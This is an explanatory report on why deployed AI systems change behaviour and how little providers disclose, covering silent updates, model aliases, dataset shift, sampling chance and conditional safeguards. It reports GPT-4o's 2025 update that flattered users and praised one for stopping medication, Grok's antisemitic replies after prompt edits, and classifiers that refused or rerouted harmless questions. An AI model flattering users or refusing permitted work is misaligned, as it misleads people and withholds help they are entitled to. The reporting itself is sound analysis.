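# How accurately deployers of AI systems understand when and why system behaviour changes

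## Deployers, providers and what it means to understand a change

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) buy or rent it from another firm. A hospital, bank or ministry connects the system to its own records and gives its staff access to it, while the firm that built the system continues to maintain it. The organisation that uses the system in its own work or product is the deployer, and the firm that develops the system or serves it to deployers is the provider. European law makes a similar distinction. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It defines a deployer as one that uses a system "under its authority" for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

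This arrangement means deployers rely on a system they do not fully control. The provider can replace the model, reword its instructions or add a safety filter. Some of these changes are silent updates, meaning that they materially affect behaviour and the provider does not disclose them with a named version and date. The deployer's own clients, forms and habits also change. Staff still have to decide, case by case, how far to trust the system's output.

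Suppose a hospital has bought a triage assistant for its emergency department. The assistant uses a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, to read the nurse's arrival notes and give each patient an urgency grade, which determines their place in the queue. In March the nurses notice that older patients who arrive dizzy are further down the queue than they were in January.

### Knowing that, knowing when and knowing why

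The hospital might know that its assistant can change, when it changes, or why it changes. Knowing when means knowing the date or, for some changes, the condition that triggers them. Knowing why means knowing what caused the change or what the provider was trying to achieve. These three kinds of knowledge rest on different evidence and permit different decisions, though people conflate them in ordinary talk.

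The hospital needs only the contract, the instructions for use or a general knowledge of software to know that the assistant can change. It can then prepare by asking for notice of updates, keeping a dated file of old notes and grades, and holding a paper protocol in reserve. But a nurse cannot use this knowledge to decide whether to believe today's grade. The knowledge is also common among specialists. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports interviews with 21 experts, nearly all of whom talked about models degrading as data drifts. One of them recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense.

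The hospital needs records to tell when the assistant's behaviour changes. For a one-off change, it needs dated inputs and outputs, or a version number it can match to a date. For behaviour that switches on and off, it needs pairs of cases that are alike except for the suspected trigger. Once it has a date, the hospital can review the file of every dizzy patient seen since then, return to the old version if the provider still offers it, or turn the assistant off, all without knowing the cause.

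The University of Michigan's hospital was in roughly this position in April 2020. It used a model from Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software, to warn staff of patients likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the same model's alerts across four health systems in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell 35%.

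It is less clear why this happened. The pandemic may have made the model less accurate, or the cancellation of elective surgery may have left the wards with sicker patients, a larger share of whom set off alerts. Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy, so their counts cannot show which explanation is right. In an earlier letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) were more definite, calling the alerts spurious and attributing them to a change in the patients. The pause was defensible under either explanation, because overstretched nurses can find even accurate alerts disruptive, but whether to retrain the model depends on the cause.

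The purpose of a change can matter as much as its cause. Suppose the triage provider retrained its assistant in February, and dizzy older patients now rank lower in the queue. If the provider retrained it because the old version placed these patients ahead of people in worse condition, the hospital may well want to keep the new order. If the provider was trying to grade children better and the older patients moved down as a side effect, the hospital will want the old order back.

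Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, coined the term update opacity for a user's inability to say why the new version gives a different output from the old one on the same input. Hatherley points out that the newer version is not necessarily right. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, set an achievable standard for explaining the difference. The user does not need a full account of the mechanism, only enough information to identify the reason for the difference, tell others and act on it. Even that information may never have been recorded, may be held in technical documentation or another department, or may arrive in a form that a clinician cannot use in the middle of a shift.

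Hatherley argues that unexplained changes in a model differ from those in a doctor's judgement because colleagues can question a human expert, and because one expert affects far fewer decisions than one model. This responds to the possible objection that doctors accept unexplained changes from one another all the time, since few could say why a consultant changed her mind or a guideline changed. The point about scale is stronger, at least for assistants built on language models, because these will also answer fluently when a nurse asks why their behaviour changed. However, the current version has no access to the workings of the old one, so its answer is weak evidence about what changed between them.

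### Four explanations of the same altered grade

What the nurses are seeing has at least four possible explanations. Running a patient's January notes through the assistant again in March would partly distinguish between them.

| Explanation | What is different in March | January's notes, run again in March |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updated the system | The model, its instructions or the software around it | Some grades shift, and stay shifted on repetition |
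| A condition triggered a rule | A circumstance, such as a long queue | The January grade, unless the condition holds during the rerun |
| The patients or the data changed | What the hospital feeds in | The January grade |
| The output varied by chance | Nothing | Grades scatter from run to run, as they would have in January |

Most people attribute a change in a system's behaviour to an update. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters identical details for two matching patients, one before an update and one after, and receives two different diagnoses. If two hospitals run copies of one system and each copy learns from local data, the copies can also give different diagnoses for matching patients on the same day, so a doctor who calls a colleague elsewhere may end up more confused.

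A conditional rule is a safeguard, filter, routing policy or instruction that alters behaviour only when some condition is met. The triage provider might pass requests to a smaller, faster model whenever more than forty patients are waiting. If March is busy, the smaller model will handle the dizzy patients more often. The rule may have been in place since the day of purchase, in which case anyone looking for the date of a change will not find one.

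Deployers set such rules too. Many hospital systems let staff mute sepsis alerts for a period. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled the effect of muting on a later version of the Epic model, using data from one regional health system. The underlying model was the same with and without muting. With muting, it scored 0.53 for separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance. This is probably because early false alarms, which are common in patients who do go on to develop sepsis, silenced the later alerts that mattered.

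The third row of the table is what specialists call dataset shift: a system underperforms because the data it meets in use no longer match the data its makers developed it on. In the formal version given by *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, the joint probability distribution of inputs *x* and outcomes *y* differs between the two settings:

P_development(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

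Because P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), the joint distribution can change through either factor. P(x) changes when the mix of patients changes, as when an urban hospital takes over rural practices. P(y | x) changes when a sign comes to mean something different. Finlayson and colleagues think this happened in 2020, when COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. They also list more ordinary causes, including new laboratory tests, new diagnostic codes and routine updates to record-keeping software that quietly redefine a variable. In the invented hospital, the IT department might have replaced a free-text box with a tick-list in February, so the assistant now receives "dizziness" instead of "nearly fainted at the sink, grey and sweating".

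Dataset shift can have a modest effect that still matters. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010, unchanged, on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, about 11 of them with sepsis, the shift led to one more missed case and seven more false alarms. Providers often respond to dataset shift by updating the model, so within a few months a hospital can see the system's behaviour change first because the data shifted and then because the model was updated.

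The remaining explanation is chance, which language models usually involve by design. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how this works. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoding routine then adds one token to the text, commonly drawn with a pseudo-random number generator, and the process repeats. Suppose that for one patient "urgent" has a probability of 0.6 and "standard" 0.4. Two runs on identical notes will then disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, they will disagree only about 2% of the time, so the grades that flip are mostly those of borderline patients.

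Fixing the generator's starting point, its seed, makes a run repeatable only if everything else stays fixed, and on a provider's shared servers it generally does not. The probabilities vary slightly with the hardware and with the batch of requests that the server handles together. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant in the borderline range between 0.2 and 0.8. Engineers can remove the variation, but *LLM-42* (2026) found that one method of doing so slows the system substantially, and suggests this may be why fully repeatable output is still used mostly for debugging and verification.

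Chance is an unlikely explanation for a consistent pattern, though. If each of twenty dizzy patients were equally likely to move up or down the queue by chance alone, all twenty would move down about once in a million tries. The nurses can infer very little from one odd grade, but twenty shifts in the same direction are evidence for one of the other explanations.

### Mental models, and predicting without explaining

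A nurse who has worked beside the assistant since autumn has a mental model of it, a picture of how it works that she uses to predict what it will do. The 1987 review *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* adds the test that a person can "run" a mental model, which means trying out an action in their head before deciding whether to take it. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) notes that mental models are partial and keep changing. Some are also wrong, and long use does not reliably correct them. The 1987 review describes students who were all experienced with calculators but disagreed about which key press makes the machine calculate.

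A person's mental model of a system can predict its behaviour well without describing its internals. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) give the example of a refrigerator, whose controls a person can learn to use well without knowing any thermodynamics. They also say that most people could probably guess how a large language model will sort posts into political and non-political. Although the model has hundreds of billions of parameters, it and the person apply roughly the same concept of "political", which is enough for the person to predict how it will sort the posts.

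In the older literature, a surrogate is a model that reproduces a system's outputs perfectly and makes no claim about how the system produces them. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* questions whether people ever hold a complete one, even of a pocket calculator. The nurse's working rules (chest pain and any mention of blood thinners go up, vague complaints go down) are a rough surrogate. They work well until March, when her forecasts start to fail. She is then the person best placed to notice that something has changed, but her rules give her no way to choose among the four explanations. Someone's ability to predict a system is therefore better evidence that they will know when it changes than that they will know why.

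Researchers also distinguish functional mental models, about how to use a system, from structural ones, about how it works. But Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that studies use "mental model" interchangeably with neighbouring terms and measure it by anything from interviews to prediction tests, which makes results hard to compare. They expect the difficulty to grow as AI systems take more actions on a user's behalf. In one of their examples, a developer believes that a coding assistant cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files for version-control software to skip. If the belief is wrong, the developer may unknowingly send confidential data to an outside firm.

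### One nurse and a whole hospital

Nobody in the invented hospital has the whole answer. The procurement officer has read the contract and knows that the provider may update the assistant without asking. An engineer can see the version number and remembers the new tick-list. The nurses know which patients slipped and roughly when this began. Only the provider knows whether it did anything and, if so, what it intended.

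*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) says that a group understands something collectively when its members hold complementary pieces of it, can find and combine them, can examine disagreements, and can keep doing so as evidence and staff change. No single member needs to understand everything, and a folder of release notes does not count as understanding unless people can connect it to what they know. By that definition, the hospital can fail to understand a change even though each employee is right about their own part, because the nurse's observation never reaches the engineer.

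Finlayson and colleagues propose a division of labour along these lines. A governance committee monitors the statistics and the institution's IT changes, clinicians flag outputs that look wrong for their patients, and the committee acknowledges their concerns. Michigan's pause came about in this way, after nurses' reports reached a committee with the authority to switch the model off. Other hospitals often lack such a process. Owens and colleagues found that several professions were involved in running hospital AI, but none had taken responsibility for maintaining it.

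The division of responsibility between deployer and provider adds another gap in understanding. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* assigns updates to the vendor, local configuration and monitoring to the institution, and the final decision to the clinician, so evidence for each of the four explanations may be held by a different party. Some of the 16 radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) saw responsibility for the AI as shared with the vendor, but vendors did not always have a clear monitoring process to pass on. A survey that asks one head of informatics whether the hospital understands its AI will mostly capture what that person knows.

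## How deployed AI systems are updated and what providers disclose

The firm that sold the hospital its triage assistant may well rent the language model inside it from another company. When a nurse saves her notes, the assistant sends them to that company's application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and receives a grade a few seconds later. Different teams, and sometimes different firms, maintain the half-dozen components that handle the request, and a change to any one component can move a patient down the queue.

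### What a request passes through

First, a router picks the machine that will handle the request and, in some systems, the model. For instance, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5's benchmark score as that of a deployed system with fallbacks, meaning that some requests go to a different model.

Software then assembles the text the model will read. It places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the nurse's notes. It may also add documents from a database or the web, which engineers call retrieval, and a list of tools the model can use, such as a dose calculator. An engineer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without retraining the model. Retrieval can change the output even when the provider has edited nothing, because the documents can change. In July 2025 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, explained that its Grok 4 model had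 no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the statement on his blog.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a provider changes by training the model further. According to the *Change Log* of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the July 2026 update of its V4-Flash model kept the architecture and size and redid only the post-training, the later stage that shapes how a finished base model responds. A hosting company can also store the same weights less precisely, which engineers call quantization. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 saves memory but slightly changes the calculation, because four bits can distinguish only 16 values, while 16 bits can distinguish 65,536. The effect is usually hard to see from outside, but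 *Silent Quantization* (2026), a personal blog post on tianpan.co, cites a complaint that aggressive quantization had garbled Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters for people whose prompts had not changed.

Filters, often separate programs that classify text as acceptable or not, may check both the request and the answer. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that Microsoft's Azure cloud turns on content filtering by default and OpenAI's own API does not, so the same OpenAI model can behave differently on each. A provider's chatbot and its API differ in a similar way. A hospital manager who tries out a model in the public chatbot may be testing a different version from the one the triage assistant calls, with a different system prompt and different filters.

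Abraham and Bucknall divide a deployed AI system into a model layer (weights and precision), a system layer (prompts, filters, retrieval, tools, routing) and a surface layer (chatbot or API). Silent updates can happen in any layer, so an undisclosed new filter can count as a silent update even if the weights have not changed.

### Snapshots and aliases

Every API request specifies a model by name. Some names identify a snapshot, which is a fixed version of the model. Others are aliases, which let the provider change which version the name refers to.

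DeepSeek's deepseek-chat was an unusually well-documented alias, a model name that the provider could reassign to new releases without customers changing their programs. DeepSeek assigned it to ten successive releases, from V2-0517 on 17 May 2024 to V3.2 on 1 December 2025. The intervals between them were irregular. Customers had the same version for 150 days in the spring and summer of 2025, but in September a new version followed the previous one after seven days. In April 2026 DeepSeek reassigned the name to V4-Flash and announced that it would withdraw the name in July. The company has continued to redirect requests in this way. When it retired V4-Flash in September 2026, it sent requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1-Flash "for compatibility".

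DeepSeek named and dated each of these updates, so a deployer who read the log knew when the model changed. The log may not help anyone understand why a particular output changed, because its entries consist mostly of benchmark gains. In the first entry, from May 2024, DeepSeek reported that the share of outputs in valid JSON, a format for structured data, rose from 78% to 85% on its internal tests. That is useful to a programmer whose software reads JSON, but a hospital could not use it to work out whether dizzy patients will rank lower.

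Aliases and snapshot names are also easy to confuse. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in its documentation page *Model IDs and versioning* that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Anthropic dropped the dates starting with the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, although it looks like an alias. The page calls the belief that it is an alias "a common misconception". Even Abraham and Bucknall, who describe the new scheme correctly in one passage, give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in another.

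Deployers who need stable behaviour are usually advised to pin a snapshot, which means always requesting it by its own identifier. In 2025 Anthropic recommended this for production use, noting that it typically moved aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release. But pinning fixes only part of the system. Anthropic commits to keeping the weights and configuration behind an existing identifier unchanged, but remains free to change the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which is the code that picks each next token. It says these changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour, and that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when customers notice something odd on a pinned model. A hospital engineer who checked only the version number could therefore wrongly tell nurses that their assistant had not changed.

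Providers also retire snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of models being retired, gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, with an exception for safety or compliance concerns. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI told developers that gpt-5-2025-08-07 would shut down on 11 December. A deployer that pinned this snapshot has six months to test a replacement, but cannot keep the old behaviour after that.

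### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and had a spiritual awakening, ChatGPT replied "I am so proud of you", according to a CNN report quoted in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a post on the OECD's AI website.

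OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff watched early usage over the weekend and concluded on Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt, which quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, a regular user could have used the old model, the new model, the new model with revised instructions, and the old model again. Differences between Saturday's answers and Monday morning's would have come from a prompt edit, and differences between Monday's and Wednesday's from a change of weights, but the two changes would have looked much alike from outside.

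Users could see GPT-4o's flattery but had little other information about the update that caused it. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. It later conceded that its release notes had said too little. One user on the company's forum, in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, asked for a simple change log in advance and the option to defer or decline an update.

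OpenAI knew what it had changed and why, but did not foresee the result. In this stage of training, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers well. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each beneficial-looking alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

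OpenAI's tests did not catch the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched on the basis of the positive results. This limits what deployers can expect from a provider's explanation. Even in a candid release note on 24 April, OpenAI would have described improvements in memory, fresher data and use of feedback, but could not have warned about flattery it had not identified. OpenAI later promised to announce even subtle updates, list their known limitations, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

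### Grok's system prompt

Grok replies to posts on the social network X, and several of its failures in 2025 came from its instructions. In February, users discovered that someone had manipulated it so that it would not name Elon Musk when asked who spreads misinformation, according to PolitiFact. On 14 May it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed both incidents to unauthorised changes to the prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The May edit bypassed the company's review process. In response, xAI promised to tighten review, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps a dated record of every edit.

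Because xAI published Grok's prompts, outsiders had information that ChatGPT's users had lacked. They could see that, over the 4 July weekend, xAI had added lines telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper also tested the prompts xAI had used at different dates by putting 41 political questions to Grok through its API. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok gave a verdict under the July prompt but not under the May prompt, when it cited a lack of "neutral statistics". This is about the best evidence outsiders can get, because the question stays fixed while the prompt changes. It is still a reconstruction, since the model that reporters reached through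 the API may not have been the one that answered on X in May.

In the worst episode, on 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and xAI paused its replies that evening. According to xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to upstream code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had reactivated a set of deprecated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see how Grok's behaviour changed, and attributed the behaviour to three passages. These told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, to reply like a human and keep things engaging, and not to be afraid of offending the politically correct.

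Willison looked for that last line in the published history of Grok's prompts and did not find it. xAI was copying prompts to the public site by hand, and the deprecated instructions had reached Grok by another route. Anyone following the public file would have seen the 4 July weekend edit, which looked like an obvious explanation, and missed the instructions that xAI blamed. The edit may also have contributed, but nobody outside xAI can tell. A partial record can be worse for a deployer than no record, because it may lead them to settle on the wrong cause. By contrast, when xAI fixed Grok 4's tendency to search for its own identity and its owner's opinions a week later, Willison could link to the exact lines it had added.

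### What nine providers publish

OpenAI and xAI wrote these accounts after public failures. Abraham and Bucknall examined what providers routinely publish. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting services, including AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Together AI.

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions in seven groups. These cover version identifiers, changelogs, whether the chatbot and API match, retirement policy, the link between safety evaluations and served versions, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. Four further questions apply only to hosts. Yes-or-no questions earn up to one point and numeric ones up to three, for a maximum of 37. Abraham and Bucknall set the scoring guide in advance and searched for counterexamples whenever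 every provider scored zero on a question.

One rater did all the scoring, using public documentation and ordinary API access, and logged more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then audited whether that evidence justified each score, but did not rescore the providers. The audit should have caught obvious errors, but it does not measure how often a second rater would have reached the same scores.

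The nine providers averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, but Cohere had a slightly higher percentage because it runs no comparable chatbot, so two questions do not apply to it. Meta had the fewest, with 8, perhaps partly because its API had a waitlist for some of the study and the rater could not inspect it directly. The separate counts are more useful to a deployer than the average.

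| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Notes on changed behaviour, beyond new launches | 4 of 9 in the text, 3 of 9 in the code beside it |
| Safety-relevant changes flagged in those notes | 2 of 9 |
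| The snapshot currently behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A public way to trace the served model to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

The paper gives conflicting figures for how many providers publish notes on behaviour changes, but by either figure most do not. Nearly all providers, however, publish detailed changelog entries on launches and prices. A deployer that relies on changelogs will therefore learn about new models but often not about changes to the model it already uses.

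The last rows of the table concern what Abraham and Bucknall call the chain of custody, the link from a published safety test to the system that customers reach. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports the model's safety testing, gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. These are names for product lines, whereas the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07. No public information connects the two, so an auditor cannot tell which snapshot produced the published scores. Anthropic came closest to providing this link, because its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests ran on the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures in that card are the highest values across several internal versions, including ones without safeguards.

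No provider met the strictest test, which requires that outsiders can verify that the served system is the evaluated one. A version label in an API response does not meet it, because outsiders must trust the provider that the label is accurate. This is probably not the most pressing problem for most hospitals, since they already trust the supplier with far more than a label. An alias list and a log of behaviour changes would help them more and would be much easier to publish.

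Hosting services add further uncertainty. Six of the seven met three of the four criteria for hosts, but only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it serves each model. Hosts also set their own retirement dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September. Deployers cannot always commission someone to compare services, because the terms of six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or contain competition clauses that could discourage it. Cohere, which has the highest percentage on the Scorecard, has the most explicit of these terms.

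Abraham and Bucknall caution that a low score shows only that public evidence is missing. A large customer may get private notices under its contract, and these would not raise a score. Abraham and Bucknall also propose triggers that would require providers to disclose changes.

### Two other audits

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a separate paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reached a similar conclusion about 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). Its standard requires a versioned record of what the developer tested, a version identifier visible through the API, and a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to new tests or narrow earlier safety claims. No provider met all three requirements in its public documentation. The two audits support each other only to a limited extent, because both looked for gaps in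 the same kind of public material.

The ICML paper also reports four small experiments on live systems. These covered answers that redirect a user for safety reasons without refusing outright, DeepSeek V3 served through different endpoints, different languages within one deployment, and identical requests repeated over 30 days. Behaviour could vary in each case. The experiments could not establish why, because no public information links the deployed system to a particular tested version.

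The industry's best-known measure of openness, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering topics from training data to economic impact. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall reflects a harder test, because the team changed the indicators in 2025 and set stricter standards for several of them (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

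Abraham and Bucknall rightly cite the Index as evidence that disclosure after deployment is among the industry's weakest areas. But the weakness that Wan and colleagues single out is in disclosing who uses the models and with what effect, not in telling customers that a system has changed. The rankings suggest that a provider can do well on one kind of disclosure and poorly on another. AI21 scored 66 on the Index, third of the 13, but came eighth of nine on the Scorecard. OpenAI led the Scorecard on points but was in an Index group that averaged 36. A procurement officer who chose a supplier by its general reputation for transparency could easily get one that is open about how it built the model but says little about when the model changes.

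### The providers' side

Providers do publish a great deal. Seven of the nine providers in the Scorecard release numerical safety results, and six compare each new version with earlier ones. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than two hundred pages long, and xAI corrects an error in its earlier reporting in the card for Grok 4.1. Abraham and Bucknall accept this and reject the idea that the missing links mean providers do not test seriously.

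They also think the links are feasible, because parts of them already exist. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels every deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the files, so a customer who notes the hash today can later check that the files are identical. This is convincing for models whose weights are public. With a closed model, the customer could not compute the hash independently and would again have to trust the provider, although a changed hash would at least be a record of the provider acknowledging a change.

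Providers have better reasons to make urgent changes quickly than to leave them undisclosed. Two days after it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI concluded that something was wrong and edited the system prompt that night. Few people would have wanted it to give notice and wait. Makers of security filters constantly need urgent fixes, because attackers find new ways around the filters. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) says that full quality checks on such filters are slow and expensive, and that its developers wanted to release urgent patches without waiting for them. They made each version of a filter unalterable and ran several versions side by side. Even an urgent patch is therefore a new version, with its own number from the moment it goes live. Customers on the old version notice no difference, and engineers can go back to it immediately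 if the patch causes problems.

Urgent safety work also accounts for few of the updates that providers document. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* classified 143 changelogs from five major developers, dating from October 2023 to January 2025. Only 4.8% of the updates focused on safety and security fixes, while 61.1% could have increased systemic risk, mostly by adding features, capabilities or new places to use the model. But changelogs contain only what providers choose to record. If urgent filter patches are the changes most likely to go unrecorded, the true share of safety and security fixes is higher, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

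In *The Silent Versioning Problem in AI Inference*, written for the hosting company DigitalOcean, Skelton (2026) says that platforms continuously update weights, switch precision, upgrade software and reroute traffic to stay competitive, all without changing the endpoint name. Hosts have reason to treat this work as maintenance because they expect customers to notice only a lower price or a faster reply.

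Providers sometimes do not know that a change they made has affected a system's behaviour. According to tianpan.co, Anthropic published a post-mortem in April 2026 on its programming assistant, Claude Code. Three overlapping changes, none of which Anthropic had advertised as a change to the model, had degraded the assistant's output for weeks before the company traced and reversed them. Better disclosure rules would not have produced a timely warning, because Anthropic had none to give. Someone comparing outputs from week to week might have noticed sooner, but few people do this. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods of detecting changes from outside are too expensive to run regularly across the many models on offer, which leaves most updates unmonitored.

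## Rules that change behaviour only under certain conditions

Even a deployer that compared outputs every week could miss a conditional rule, because such a rule does not affect most requests. If the triage assistant switches to a smaller model only when the queue is long, tests run on quiet days will not reveal the switch.

### How a rule takes effect

A conditional rule consists of a check and a response. The check may be based on the request, the account (its country, say, or whether the provider has vetted its owner) or the conversation so far. Some checks are instructions in the system prompt, such as one to give a helpline number if the user mentions suicide. Others are classifiers, such as the filters that screen requests and answers. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage check in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. For every request, a probe reads the model's activations (the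 numbers the model computes while processing text) and passes anything suspicious to the second stage.

When a request triggers the check, the system may refuse, answer differently or fall back to another model. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the response depends on how the customer reaches the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the web and phone apps send a flagged request to the latest Claude Opus model, which is less capable, and notify the user. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a reason, but developers can opt in to a fallback. The same note could therefore get a weaker model's answer in one hospital and no answer in another.

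A flagged request can also affect later ones. After a fallback in the API, later requests in the same conversation that allow fallback go straight to the substitute model for about an hour, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Refusals and fallback*. Anthropic does not guarantee this, so the original model may answer again at any time. A nurse who pastes the same text into a new conversation may get an answer from a different model.

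### A known rule with an unknown boundary

In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic told customers that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. But customers could not tell from this whether a particular question would trigger the fallback. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered it the day after launch. Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal response.

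The boundary between allowed and blocked requests is hard to state because the classifier learns it from examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff write rules separating allowed from restricted content, produce training examples based on those rules, and train the classifier on the examples. The actual boundary depends on how the trained classifier handles each new request. Anthropic also includes a safety margin, blocking some requests that are very likely harmless. A deployer could read every rule and still mispredict the cases in that margin.

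The conditions that trigger a fallback can also change. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It expected users to notice the difference on everyday health questions, such as interpreting laboratory results and understanding symptoms. If the hospital's assistant had been running on Fable 5, a different model might have begun grading some of its patients that day, even though the hospital was still requesting Fable 5. An earlier change had the opposite effect. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after a suspension, it added a classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledged.

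How often a rule applies also depends on the task. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, and 20.9% of the trials hit a safety refusal and finished on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, scored 88%. On SWE-bench Pro, another test of software engineering, Fable 5 scored only 0.3 points below Mythos 5. A company that relied on SWE-bench Pro would have had little warning of how often refusals could switch tasks like those in Terminal-Bench to Opus 4.8.

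### The invisible safeguard in Claude Fable 5

The launch post of 9 June 2026 said that Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In all three areas, Anthropic promised to tell users when a request fell back to Opus 4.8. It described a fourth safeguard only on page 13 of the 319-page system card. That safeguard targeted requests for help with developing frontier large language models (LLMs), the most advanced models of their kind, such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and chips for machine learning.

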